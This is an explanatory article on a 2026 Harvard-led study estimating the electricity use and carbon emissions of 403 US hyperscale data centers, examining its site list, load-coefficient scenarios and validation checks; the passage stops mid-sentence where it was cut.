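# Electricity use and carbon emissions of 403 US hyperscale data centers: the Harvard-led study of 2026

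## The study and the terms it uses

Data centers are buildings full of computers that run cloud services, websites and artificial intelligence (AI) models. The largest are called hyperscale data centers. On 16 November 2026, the journal *Nature Sustainability* published a Harvard-led study of 403 hyperscale sites in the United States. The researchers estimated how much electricity the sites used from May 2024 to April 2025, and how much carbon dioxide (CO2) power plants emitted in generating it.

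The paper's title is *Assessing the carbon emissions and energy consumption of US hyperscale data centres*. The lead author, Gianluca Guidi, is a postdoctoral fellow in biostatistics at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and is also affiliated with the University of Pisa and the IMT School of Advanced Studies in Lucca, Italy. Francesca Dominici, a professor of biostatistics at Harvard, is the corresponding author. The last author, Falco Bargagli-Stoffi, works at Harvard and the UCLA Fielding School of Public Health. One co-author is from the Environmental Systems Research Institute, which makes mapping software, and another is from Baxtel, which sells information about data centers.

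The team wanted to know how much electricity the largest US data centers use and which fuels power plants burn to supply it. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, recalls that nobody could tell them precisely. Operators rarely publish their sites' locations or power use, and almost no earlier work had examined individual buildings. The team therefore used lists of sites, satellite images and government data on power plants.

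Most of the published results below come from Dominici's account. The central electricity figure comes from *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026), a Newsweek article that draws on Harvard's announcement. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives the same figure.

| Result, May 2024 to April 2025 | Central estimate | Range | Where it appears |
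|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers in the study | 403 | none | Dominici |
| Electricity used, in terawatt-hours (TWh) | 82 | 68 to 99 | Edwards (central), Dominici (range) |
| Share of all US electricity | 1.8% | 1.5 to 2.2% | Dominici |
| CO2 emitted, in million metric tons (Mt) | 25.7 | 21 to 31 | Dominici |
| Share of the electricity from fossil fuels | about 54% | none | Dominici |

Virginia has 142 of the 403 data centers, and they use 21 TWh, about a quarter of the total electricity. Virginia, Oregon (11 TWh), Ohio (9 TWh) and Iowa (7 TWh) together account for more than half of the total.

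The study's method is described only in an earlier version, the preprint *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), posted online in June, five months before publication. It gives the definitions, the capacities of the sites and the steps of the calculation. Its electricity totals and fuel shares match the published ones, which suggests that those parts of the work did not change. But the emissions total fell from about 45 Mt in June to 25.7 Mt in November, so it matters which version an emissions figure comes from.

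The team could not observe how hard each site was running, so in the preprint it used four scenarios, each applying one assumed average level of use to all 403 sites. These scenarios produce the ranges in the table. A higher scenario raises every site's consumption by the same proportion, so emissions rise in step and the fossil share stays at 54%. Dividing the published tons by the published terawatt-hours gives roughly 310 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour at the bottom, middle and top of the range. The range of 21 to 31 Mt therefore covers only uncertainty about how hard the sites run. It is not a statistical confidence interval, and it leaves out any error in the list of sites, in their recorded capacities or in the matching of sites to power plants. In the preprint, Guidi and colleagues treat missing sites as a further source of uncertainty, outside the scenario range.

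Borenstein and McDermott report that several outside experts found the conclusions realistic and thought modeling was a reasonable approach, given how little the companies disclose.

### Power, energy and other terms

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. Engineers measure the power of large sites in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. A site that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours, or a billion of the kilowatt-hours (kWh) that appear on a household bill. Borenstein and McDermott equate 82 TWh with the annual use of nearly 7 million homes, or about 12,000 kWh per home. Since a year has 8,760 hours, 82 TWh in a year is an average draw of about 9,400 MW.

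Units of power and energy are easy to confuse. Kobie (2026), in *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark*, gives the sites' consumption as "between 68 and 99 terawatts", but the correct unit is terawatt-hours. A terawatt is a million megawatts. If 82 TWh is 1.8% of US electricity, the whole country draws about half a terawatt on average, so 68 terawatts would be more than a hundred times national demand.

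*Facility capacity* is the most power that a site's electrical infrastructure can deliver, in megawatts. It covers the computers, cooling and other overhead. In the June preprint, the average site has a capacity of 39.9 MW and the median site 36 MW. A 40 MW site running at full capacity all year would use 40 MW × 8,760 hours = 350,400 MWh, or about 0.35 TWh.

The *load coefficient*, written u, is the fraction of facility capacity that a site draws on average over a year. It is below 1 because sites do not run at full capacity all year. In the central scenario u is 0.58, so the 40 MW site draws 23.2 MW on average and uses about 0.20 TWh a year.

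A *balancing authority* matches electricity supply and demand within a defined part of the grid. PJM, for example, does this for Virginia and other parts of the mid-Atlantic and the Midwest. The team treats all sites within one authority's territory as drawing on the same mix of power plants, so a data center in Virginia and one in Ohio are assigned the same mix if both are in PJM's territory.

*Carbon intensity* is the amount of CO2 that power plants emit per unit of electricity, in grams per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh). At 400 g/kWh, one terawatt-hour produces 400,000 metric tons of CO2. Carbon intensity varies by region. Dominici notes that a kilowatt-hour used in Wyoming produced more than twice as much CO2 as one used in Oregon.

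### The calculation in four steps

1. **List the sites.** The team compiled an inventory of hyperscale data centers, with the location and capacity of each, and checked it against satellite imagery.

2. **Estimate consumption.** For each site they multiplied three numbers: annual electricity = facility capacity × hours in the year × u.

3. **Assign power plants.** They placed each site in the territory of its balancing authority and divided its consumption among the power plants there, in proportion to what each plant generated over the year. If a plant produced 10% of the region's electricity, they assumed that it supplied 10% of the data centers' demand.

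4. **Add up emissions.** They took each plant's emissions per unit of electricity from eGRID, the US Environmental Protection Agency's database of power plants, applied them to the electricity assigned to that plant, and summed the results by region, by state and for the country.

The 40 MW site from the earlier example uses about 203,000 MWh a year at u = 0.58. Suppose gas plants emitting 400 g/kWh generate 60% of its region's electricity, and nuclear plants and wind farms, which burn no fossil fuel, generate the rest. The calculation assigns 60% of the site's consumption to gas. The carbon intensity of its supply is then 0.6 × 400 = 240 g/kWh, and its emissions for the year are about 49,000 metric tons.

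Outsiders can check some of these inputs. Satellite images show whether a building exists, and eGRID and the team's code are public. But only the operator knows how hard a given building runs, so u remains an assumption. Any rule for dividing a building's electricity use among power plants is an accounting convention, because all the plants in a region feed a shared grid and nobody can trace the electricity in one building back to one plant. The study's rule does not account for contracts that a company may have signed to buy wind or solar power.

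### Metric tons and short tons

News reports have given the emissions total as both 25.7 million and 28.3 million tons. These are the same estimate, first in metric tons and then in short tons. A metric ton is 1,000 kilograms. A short ton, the ordinary American ton, is 2,000 pounds, or about 907 kilograms, so one metric ton is about 1.10 short tons. Borenstein and McDermott print both figures side by side. The summary line of PBS News' *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026) gives only the larger figure and doesn't specify the type of ton.

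The confusion is worse because 28.3 falls within the uncertainty range in metric tons, 21 to 31 million, so it can be mistaken for a second, higher estimate. In short tons, the range is about 23 to 34 million. The journalist Emily Atkin gave the result as 31 million metric tons a year, which is the top of the range rather than the central estimate.

News reports also differ on how the result compares with earlier work. The last peer-reviewed estimate for hyperscale sites, which used data from 2018, was 10.5 Mt. The new central figure is about 2.4 times that, and the full range runs from two to three times. Much of the gap may be growth, because the industry expanded quickly in the more than five years between the periods the two estimates describe. Kobie opens with "three times the emissions as previously estimated", which takes the upper end of the range and makes the older figure sound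 like a mistake.

### From bitcoin mining to hyperscale sites

The project grew out of earlier research on cryptocurrency data centers. In 2023 a New York Times investigation of air pollution from cryptocurrency mining caught the attention of Dominici's group, which had long traced air pollution to its sources to study its effects on health. The group then wrote a paper on the pollution linked to US bitcoin mining. Dominici dates the paper to 2024, but the reference list of the June preprint gives *Nature Communications*, 2025. Because that paper had covered mining, the team excluded cryptocurrency sites from all its later work.

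In November 2024 the team posted a preprint, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which covered 2,132 US data centers of all sizes from September 2023 to August 2024. Most were small, with a median capacity of 4.5 MW and a mean of 13.75 MW. The team followed the same four steps but assumed that every site ran at 75% of its capacity. That gives 2,132 × 13.75 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.75, or about 193 TWh, more than 4% of US electricity. The emissions came to about 105 Mt of CO2 equivalent, a measure that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The team named the uniform 75% as a limitation, since a small company's server building and a hyperscale campus may run very differently, but the industry keeps the data needed for a more accurate estimate private.

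They then narrowed the work to hyperscale sites. According to the June preprint, they did so because these sites are more visible and better documented, which makes the estimates more reliable, and because they account for a growing share of the industry's electricity use. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) is an intermediate draft on the same 403 sites, uploaded to a Harvard website in February 2026. It puts the sites' share of US electricity use at "at least 2.10%", with almost 60% of that electricity coming from fossil fuels. Its figures for emissions and carbon intensity imply consumption of about 93 TWh, the same result as one of the June preprint's four scenarios (u = 0.663).

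By June the team had made the lower figure of 82 TWh its central case and dropped the words "at least". The team reasons in the preprint that missing sites lower the total but the assumed load could raise or lower it, so it no longer presents the total as a strict lower bound. This more cautious claim seems better than the one in the draft, since a value of u that is too high could cancel out the effect of the missing sites.

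Harvard announced the paper the day it was published. Brownstein (2026), in *Hyperscale data centers’ energy consumption, carbon emissions newly estimated by researchers*, compared the sites' electricity use and emissions to those of some US states. The paper does not estimate health effects, the subject that first led the group to study data centers. Dominici says estimating them is the next step.

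## What counts as a hyperscale data center, and how 403 were found

Analysts use "hyperscale" to describe at least two things, a kind of company and a size of building. The Nicholas Institute (2025), an environmental policy institute at Duke University, applies "hyperscalers" to large cloud providers such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Dovetail Partners, an environmental nonprofit, counts any type of data center as hyperscale if it is large enough, and says a single one may need 50 to 100 MW or more around the clock.

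In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues combine the two approaches and add a test of what the building looks like. A site must meet three criteria:

1. Its operator is a hyperscale cloud or content company, or a colocation firm (a landlord for other companies' servers) that serves such companies at scale.
2. Its facility capacity, reported or inferred, is in the tens of megawatts.
3. Its building or campus looks like large modular hyperscale construction, both in aerial images and on maps of building outlines.

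"Modular" means the operator builds in repeated units, typically about 2,000 square meters each, and adds more as demand grows. The median building in the study covers about 20,400 square meters, roughly four American football fields.

All three criteria leave room for judgment. The team doesn't list the companies that count as hyperscale, and "tens of megawatts" could start at 10 or 20. The February draft by Guidi and colleagues was even looser. It described hyperscale sites as "facilities with an average power capacity of 40 MW", which is the average of the sample and can't be used to decide whether a given building belongs in it.

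The choice of cutoff strongly affects the totals. The February draft divides the 403 sites into four equal groups by capacity. The lowest quarter have about 21 MW or less, and the highest quarter have more than 50 MW. A 50 MW cutoff would remove about 300 sites and, based on those group limits and the average of 39.9 MW, between a third and two thirds of the electricity. That is a bigger change than the whole range from 68 to 99 TWh.

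### Other kinds of data center

An enterprise data center serves the company that owns it, such as a bank that runs its own servers. Dovetail Partners gives a range of 5 to 20 MW for enterprise centers and small "edge" sites close to users. In-house centers' share of the electricity used by US servers fell from more than 60% in 2014 to nearly 10% by 2023, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that Guidi and colleagues cite.

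Colocation firms rent out space, power and cooling in buildings they own, and tenants bring their own servers. A traditional colocation site has many small tenants, but these firms also build very large data centers for cloud companies, and the team counts those as hyperscale.

Cryptocurrency mines, which the team excludes, can draw as much power as a hyperscale site, but they use different hardware and cooling.

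A large enterprise data center and a smaller hyperscale one may both have 20 MW of capacity, so at around that size the operator determines which type a center is.

### Campuses, rented buildings and compact AI sites

Cloud companies often put several near-identical buildings on one plot. The criteria allow a site to be a building or a campus, but the team's matching procedure ties each record to one address and one building outline. A campus of five buildings could therefore count as one site or five, depending on how the original list recorded it. This affects the count of 403 and the averages per site, but not the national total, as long as each megawatt is counted once.

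The preprint includes two sites in Wyoming, which use an average of 0.61 TWh each in the central scenario. That implies a capacity of about 120 MW per site. The buildings average 18,000 square meters, so the power density is about 6.7 kilowatts per square meter, compared with about 1.6 for the whole sample. Either these two buildings have an exceptionally high power density, or the capacity figure covers a whole campus and the floor area covers only one building on it. Guidi and colleagues do not discuss the case. The same ambiguity may explain part of the difference in average implied capacity per site between Virginia (about 29 MW) and Nebraska (about 86 MW).

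A colocation building that one cloud company rents in full meets the operator criterion, because the landlord serves a hyperscale tenant at scale. If the cloud company is one of dozens of tenants, whether the building meets the criterion depends on what "at scale" means, and the team sets no threshold. Either way, the 403 sites include more than the buildings that the big cloud companies own.

The building criterion is hardest to apply to compact AI sites. AI chips draw a lot of power in a small space, so a building with a modest footprint can have a very large capacity. The team therefore set no minimum floor area, but it still looked for long, uniform halls, which some new AI sites don't have. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI, a research group that maps large AI data centers, describes a Meta site that mixes weatherproof tents, colocation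 facilities and the company's usual data center buildings. The tents would be hard to recognize as hyperscale construction from the air.

The operator criterion is also hard to apply to Colossus 2, a site near Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. According to TechSpot, Musk has said that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors are running there. At roughly a kilowatt each, the processors alone would draw more than 100 MW, so the site easily meets the capacity criterion. It is less clear whether an AI developer is a "cloud/content provider". The team's list is confidential, so outsiders cannot see how the team treated sites like these, or whether they were open early enough to qualify.

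### From 675 records to 403 sites

According to the preprint, the team started from a commercial list of data centers and then used satellite images to check it. A data center that was not on the list could not be included in the study, however visible it was from above. Some accounts suggest instead that the researchers found the sites by searching satellite images. Edwards writes that they identified the 403 data centers "using satellite imagery", and Dominici herself says "we went looking from above". A Wired report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Just 400 US Data Centers Use More Electricity Than Michigan* (2026), is more accurate in describing "a mix of industry research and satellite data".

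The list came from Baxtel, and the team worked through it as follows:

1. Baxtel supplied records of 675 US hyperscale data centers, with the operator's name, the address and the coordinates. It had the power capacity of 397 of them and the floor area of 392.
2. The team converted each address into a point on the roof of the building or at the center of the land parcel. Ordinary geocoding often puts the point on the street, where it would match no building.
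3. They laid these points over building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, with more than 64 million US buildings. If a point fell inside an outline, they calculated the area of the outline and assigned it to the site.
4. They examined high-resolution satellite and aerial images of each point and its surroundings. They looked for large, uniform buildings, several structures of similar size, and visible electrical equipment.
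5. They kept a site if the point, the outline, the image and the surroundings were all consistent with a hyperscale data center. They excluded the others or flagged them as unresolved.

This left 403 sites. Where Baxtel and the map gave different floor areas, the team used Baxtel's, which it considered more accurate and more up to date.

Baxtel compiles its database from news reports, satellite images, direct contact with operators, and audits by firms that connect networks inside data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that such lists, including Baxtel's, vary in completeness and accuracy, and recommends satellite images as an extra, independent check. The Harvard-led team used them this way. The last peer-reviewed estimate, based on 2018 data, also relied on private data providers, but as far as the team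 knows, nobody checked its list against satellite images.

However, the images can confirm only part of the definition. They show a large building with heavy electrical equipment at the address, but not who rents it, and its capacity in megawatts can't be read directly from them. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of some sites from the cooling equipment visible in images, but Guidi and colleagues used images only to confirm what a site was and to measure it. They relied on Baxtel for the operator and the capacity.

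The image check also seems to have changed the list very little. Baxtel listed a capacity for 397 of its 675 records, and 397 of the final 403 sites have a reported capacity. If these are the same 397, every record with a known capacity passed the check, and only 6 of the other 278 records made it into the study. The study would then consist almost entirely of hyperscale sites for which Baxtel had a capacity. The preprint does not mention the match.

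In a smaller inconsistency, the team reports floor areas for all 403 sites in one place but says in another that it filled in a few missing ones with regional averages. An outline on a map also gives only a building's ground area, so a two-story data center has about twice the floor space shown by its outline. Neither problem affects the electricity total much, because the team calculates consumption from megawatts.

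### How good the capacity figures are

The study therefore depends almost entirely on Baxtel's megawatt figures. The team treats them as the capacity of the whole facility, which it says is how industry databases usually report capacity. It had no separate figures for computers and cooling, so it could not check this at each site. If some operators gave Baxtel only the power available to their computers, those facilities have more capacity than Baxtel lists, and the study underestimates their electricity use.

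The team checked whether the figures were plausible by dividing each site's capacity by its floor area. After removing outliers, it got an average of about 1,625 watts per square meter, close to the 1,743 that a Goldman Sachs report gives for current data centers. The medians for hot and cold climates were also close to each other, between about 1,540 and 1,600 watts per square meter. This check would reveal figures that were wrong by a factor of five but not a 15% overestimate across all sites, so Guidi and colleagues call it a plausibility check, not a validation.

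Six sites had no reported capacity, so the team estimated it with a gradient boosting regression tree, a machine-learning model made of many small decision trees. Each tree splits the sites by simple tests, such as whether the floor area exceeds a certain value. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The team trained the model on the 397 sites with known capacity, using floor area, climate and balancing authority as inputs.

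To measure its accuracy, they hid some of the known capacities, had the model predict them and compared the results. One measure of success is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average every time. The result depends heavily on which sites they hid:

| Sites hidden from the model | R² | Average error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| One random 15% of sites | 0.81 | 8.1 |
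| A random 15%, repeated with different draws | 0.49 | 10.4 |
| All sites in a balancing authority | 0.67 | 12.3 |
| All sites in a state | 0.61 | 11.8 |
| All sites in a climate group | 0.28 | 13.5 |

The 0.81 comes from a lucky draw, and the team labels it illustrative. If the six sites resemble the others, the repeated random draws are the fairest guide, with an average error of about 10 MW on sites with a median capacity of 36 MW. Guidi and colleagues recommend the climate result, which is poor, as the benchmark for predictions about new parts of the country.

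The model unexpectedly does better on whole unseen regions than on random sites. This may be because a few very large sites dominate the score whenever they are in a random test set of about 60. The team suggests instead that sites within one region are similar in capacity, and that random draws put neighboring sites into both the training and the test data. These explanations are less likely, because similar sites normally make a high R² harder to reach in the regional test, and neighbors in the training data normally make the random test easier.

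This has little effect on the study's results, because the model supplied only six of the 403 capacities. When the team dropped those sites, the central electricity total fell from 81.8 to 81.0 TWh, and the preprint's emissions total also fell by about 1%. If the model were wrong in the same direction for all six sites by 13.5 MW, its average error in the hardest test, the electricity total would change by about 0.4 TWh, or half a percent.

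### The 272 missing records

The team left out 272 of Baxtel's 675 records (40%), which is a much larger source of error. Guidi and colleagues list several possible reasons: some addresses have no rooftop point, images and maps can be out of date, an address can lead to the wrong building on a campus, and the newest data centers may not appear on any map yet. They do not say how many records failed for each reason, or how many were not hyperscale sites.

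If all 272 were operating and used as much electricity as the average site in the study, about 0.2 TWh a year, they would add 55 TWh and bring the central estimate to 137 TWh. At half the average use, they would add about 28 TWh. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody outside the project knows what the missing records contain. The team estimates its coverage at 56 to 82% when measured by electricity use instead of number of records.

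The team argues, correctly, that gaps among smaller sites have little influence on national totals because the largest sites use a disproportionate share of the electricity. But the preprint presents no evidence that the missing sites are small. New sites may be overrepresented among them, because the OpenStreetMap outlines date from 29 March 2024, a month before the study period began, and a building that went up later would have no outline to match. New sites also tend to be big. Guidi told Wired that some of the campuses companies now propose are "substantially larger than the typical facility in our dataset".

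The study leaves out a larger share of sites than the team's earlier work did. Wisconsin Energy Institute's *AI’s emissions are about to skyrocket even further* puts the 2,132 data centers in the 2024 preprint at 78% of all US facilities. The new study covers 60% of the hyperscale records, even though the team chose hyperscale sites partly because they are better documented. Stricter requirements for each record may explain the difference.

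Missing records could also distort the geographic distribution, because rooftop points are not equally available across the country and some states may have lost more sites than others. The team assumes that Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa dominate nationally much as they do in the sample. This seems safe for Virginia, which has 142 sites, but a few missing campuses could greatly change the results for states with only two or eight sites in the sample.

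### Who can check the list

Eric Bell, one of the preprint's authors, works at Baxtel, which was also listed as an author affiliation on the 2024 preprint by Guidi and colleagues. The June preprint declares no competing interests. The only specific contribution it lists for Bell is reviewing and editing the text, which all the authors did, and it credits others with collecting the data.

Baxtel has no obvious reason to want a high or a low total. But a prominent paper is good publicity for the data it sells, so the declaration should probably have mentioned the connection, although Bell's affiliation is printed on the first page. The more practical concern is that the preprint relies on Baxtel to check its own data, which the team describes as "independently verified by Baxtel's expert researchers". The only outside check was the team's own, and it covered location, appearance and floor area.

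Readers cannot repeat that check. A data use agreement forbids the team from publishing the sites' names or coordinates, on the grounds that they are commercially sensitive. Researchers can request the dataset only to collaborate with the team. The team instead offers totals by state and balancing authority, anonymized inputs for the capacity model, and a synthetic dataset. The synthetic data approximate the real distribution of each variable separately, so they can be used to test whether the code runs but not whether the results are right.

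Dominici says that "anyone can check our work" because the code is public, and this is largely true of the calculation. An outsider can follow every formula, and a researcher with Baxtel's records could rerun the whole analysis. But outsiders cannot check whether a particular building belongs on the list or has the capacity that Baxtel recorded. The closest they can get is the team's online map, which shows the number of sites and their estimated electricity use by county. In a county with a single hyperscale data center, a local reader could compare the estimate with any information available from the utility or building permits.

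## From capacity to consumption: how the 82 terawatt-hours were calculated

The team estimated consumption by multiplying Baxtel's capacity figures by the load coefficient, u. The 403 sites have a combined capacity of about 16,080 MW. If they all ran at full capacity all year, they would use 141 TWh, about 3% of US electricity. Applying the central value of u, 0.58, reduces this to 82 TWh. This assumption lowers the estimate by 59 TWh, slightly more than the 55 TWh that the 272 missing records would add if each represented an average site.

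### Why a site draws less than its capacity

*A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) divides a data center's electricity demand into computing equipment, cooling, losses in transformers and other power equipment, and smaller loads such as lighting, security and controls. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power used by the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.32, a site uses another 0.32 kWh for every 1 kWh that reaches its computing equipment. PUE changes with the weather because cooling takes more power on hot days.

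Operators build for the worst case. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, in *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, explain that companies usually contract with utilities for the highest demand a site could theoretically reach, and size their own equipment to match, although average demand is much lower. They calculate the power a site must be able to deliver as follows:

design load = number of servers × maximum power per server × PUE99 × 1.05

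PUE99 is the PUE that a site exceeds in only 1% of the hours in a year, mostly the hottest ones. The 1.05 is a 5% margin for equipment that fails or malfunctions.

Suppose a site has 1,000 of the AI servers that Newkirk and colleagues model, and its PUE is 1.20 on average and 1.30 in the hottest hours. Each server contains eight Nvidia H100 chips, draws at most 8.5 kW, and averages 7.3 kW while training an AI model. The operator then builds for 1,000 × 8.5 kW × 1.30 × 1.05, or 11.6 MW. The average draw is 1,000 × 7.3 kW × 1.20, or 8.8 MW. Even with every server working all year, the site draws only about three quarters of its capacity.

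An operator may also build for the power on the server's label instead of the highest power measured. The power supply in these servers is rated at 10.2 kW, well above the measured 8.5 kW. Designing for 10.2 kW raises the capacity in the example to 13.9 MW and lowers u to 0.63, but doesn't change the electricity used.

Companies also leave room for growth, and may install transformers and cooling before all the servers arrive. A building with half its halls empty would have a low u, but the calculation would still count its full capacity. The team multiplies every site's capacity by a full year's hours, even if the site opened partway through the study period.

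Finally, most servers are not busy all the time. An idle server still draws power, but much less than a busy one. In ordinary cloud data centers, this lowers average power draw considerably.

### The calculation

Because u is the same at every site, the national total is 16,080 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58, or about 82 TWh. Raising u by 0.01 adds 1.4 TWh, roughly the annual use of seven average sites.

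By the same calculation, the median site, with a capacity of 36 MW, uses about 183 gigawatt-hours (GWh, thousandths of a terawatt-hour) a year. But Guidi and colleagues list 209 GWh in the June preprint. That number fits u = 0.663, the value they used in the February draft, so they probably forgot to update the median. The national totals do not have this error.

Using one value of u for every site makes the estimates for single buildings much less reliable than the total. If half the capacity ran at u = 0.38 and the other half at 0.78, the total would still be 82 TWh, but every site's estimate would be far off. A mismatch between the team's estimate for one building and a utility's records would therefore, on its own, be weak evidence against the national figure.

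### Where the four values of u come from

The lowest and highest of the preprint's four scenarios match the published range, so the team presumably kept the same values in the final paper.

| Scenario in the preprint | u | Electricity (TWh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-load | 0.48 | 67.7 | Ordinary servers, site built for their rated power |
| Intermediate-low (central) | 0.58 | 81.8 | Ordinary servers, site built for their highest measured power |
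| Intermediate-high | 0.663 | 93.5 | Average draw of the servers themselves, applied to the whole site |
| AI-weighted high | 0.70 | 98.6 | Sites that mainly train AI models |

The value 0.663 is the oldest. It rests on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's work on US servers, which indicates that hyperscale servers run at full power about 48.8% of the time. In the other 51.2% they are idle and draw 34.2% of full power. The average is:

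0.488 × 1.0 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663

In the February draft, Guidi and colleagues applied this number to all 403 sites and called it the "average annual uptime, or utilization rate". Neither term describes u well. Uptime normally means the share of hours a site is running, and a data center can run every hour of the year while drawing 58% of its capacity.

The larger problem is that 0.663 is the ratio of a server's average power to that server's own maximum. A site's capacity is larger than what it needs to run its servers at full power on an ordinary day, because it includes allowances for hot weather, faults and growth. Applying 0.663 to the whole capacity assumes that those allowances are also in use 66.3% of the time. The team acknowledges that this scenario probably overstates consumption, by about 9 to 18 percentage points of capacity according to modeling by Newkirk and colleagues,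 but kept it for continuity with earlier estimates.

The values 0.48 and 0.58 come from that modeling, which starts with the servers and works outward to the building. The 1,000-server example shows roughly how they arise. If the AI servers are replaced with ordinary ones that draw 66.3% of their maximum on average, and the assumed PUEs stay at 1.20 and 1.30, then u = 0.663 × 1.20 / (1.30 × 1.05), or 0.58. If the operator builds for rated power instead, u falls to 0.49. These results depend on the PUEs chosen for the example, but they suggest that the team's low and central scenarios differ mostly in how cautiously operators size their sites.

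For sites that train AI models, the modeling by Newkirk and colleagues gives 0.62 with rated power and 0.75 with measured power. The team used 0.70 for all 403 sites, although it believes that specialized AI sites are still relatively few. At 0.75, the total would be about 106 TWh.

### What the range means

The team has not assigned a probability to any of the four scenarios, so the likelihood that the true figure lies between 68 and 99 TWh is unknown.

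A statistical confidence interval would also be unsuitable for this kind of error. Suppose the sites were all the same size, 0.58 was right on average, and individual sites typically differed from it by 0.20 in either direction, independently of one another. Over 403 sites, the high and low values would largely cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 0.01 in the average, or 1.4 TWh in the total. But if operators everywhere leave more spare capacity than the team assumes, the error has the same direction at every site, and adding more sites would not reduce it.

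### The check based on PUE

The team had a second reason for choosing 0.58. It calculated u in another way for the eight balancing authorities where the sites use the most electricity, using the typical PUE for each region's climate. The PUEs come from a 2022 model of data center cooling by Nuoa Lei and Eric Masanet. The formula is:

u = 0.59 × PUE / R, with R = 1.30

The 0.59 is the servers' average power as a fraction of their rated power. It is lower than 0.663 because the team assumes here that a busy server draws only 85% of its rating: 0.488 × 0.85 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.59. Multiplying by PUE adds cooling and other overhead. R stands for the extra capacity that operators build, and the team calls its value of 1.30 "illustrative".

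In PJM the assumed PUE is 1.32, so u = 0.59 × 1.32 / 1.30, or 0.60. The value of u is 0.64 for the Texas grid, which has a hot, humid climate and a PUE of 1.42, and 0.54 for PacifiCorp's western grid, which has a mild marine climate and a PUE of 1.18. The average, weighted by each region's electricity use, is 0.59, very close to the central scenario. PJM influences this average most because it accounts for half of the electricity in the eight regions.

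The preprint includes a table of results for other inputs. The last column here shows each result converted into a national total for the 403 sites.

| Server input | R | Resulting u | National total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.663 (rated power) | 1.20 | 0.71 | 100 |
| 0.663 (rated power) | 1.30 | 0.66 | 93 |
| 0.59 (measured power) | 1.20 | 0.64 | 90 |
| 0.59 (measured power) | 1.30 | 0.59 | 83 |

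Only the last row supports the central scenario. The top row is higher than the study's highest scenario. The team tried no value of R above 1.30, but a larger value would lower the result, and R = 1.60 would give about 0.48, the bottom of the study's range. The team could have obtained any of its four scenarios by choosing R.

The close match in the last row also has an arithmetical cause. The average PUE across the eight regions, weighted by electricity use, is about 1.29, so multiplying by it and dividing by 1.30 leaves the formula's initial 0.59 almost unchanged. The climate data affect the differences between regions but have little influence on the national average.

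The team rejects the first two rows, arguing that using rated power together with R would count contingency twice. This explanation is hard to follow, because double counting would make the sites look emptier than they are and so lower u, but those rows give higher values of u.

The comparison with Newkirk and colleagues has a similar problem. In their modeling, moving from rated to measured power raises u from 0.48 to 0.58, because the operator builds a smaller site for the same servers. In the PUE check, the same change lowers u from 0.66 to 0.59, because the servers draw less power and the site stays the same size. Both results are labeled "measured-max", but the label refers to different things, so the agreement between 0.58 and 0.59 is probably partly a coincidence.

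The meaning of R is also unclear. The team describes it as a margin for contingency and headroom, but in the formula it is the ratio of the whole site's capacity to the rated power of its servers, so it has to cover cooling as well. When all the servers are busy, they draw 0.85 of their rated power, so at PJM's PUE of 1.32 the site draws 1.12 times the servers' rated power. A capacity of 1.30 is only 16% above that, to cover hot days, faults and growth. In Texas the margin is 8%. If operators instead allow for cooling first and then add 30%, PUE drops out of the formula, and u is 0.59 / 1.30, or 0.45. The national total would then be 64 TWh, below the study's lowest scenario.

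The check shares most of its inputs with the estimates it is meant to test, although the team calls it "independent". It uses the same server figures, 0.488 and 0.342, as the 0.663 scenario. The modeling behind 0.48 and 0.58 also uses Lawrence Berkeley parameters, and Newkirk and colleagues take their cooling efficiencies from Lei and Masanet. If hyperscale servers are busy 60% of the time, all of these estimates are too low.

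The assumed PUEs are also uncertain, because they are averages for a climate zone and efficiency depends heavily on the cooling equipment. Newkirk and colleagues put the PUE of systems that cool with outside air or water between 1.05 and 1.4, depending on the weather. Across that span, u would range from 0.48 to 0.64 with the team's other inputs unchanged.

Elsewhere in the preprint, Guidi and colleagues more cautiously call the result a back-of-envelope calculation and an "order-of-magnitude calibration". That is fair, because the check shows that a value around 0.6 is physically reasonable but can't show that 0.58 is better than 0.48 or 0.663.

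### Comparing u with measured and simulated loads

Measurements from real sites would be better evidence, but many published figures that look comparable measure something else. Grid planners often use the load factor, a site's average demand divided by its highest demand. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026), a modeling study, assumes a load factor of 90% for data centers. This is consistent with u = 0.58, because a site may never come close to its full capacity. If its highest demand is 65% of capacity and its load factor is 90%, then u = 0.65 × 0.90, or about 0.58.

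Both factors in that multiplication appear in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). The researchers measured the power that AI workloads use and simulated a 10 MW colocation data center running them. They based the timing and size of the jobs on records from a data center at Shanghai AI Lab, where researchers develop new models. Even with every server in use, the simulated site drew no more than about 7.3 MW, or 73% of the power it was designed for.

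The researchers ran the simulation at four levels of average server use and reported the ratio of peak to average power for each. Since the peak cannot exceed 7.3 MW, these ratios set an upper limit on u:

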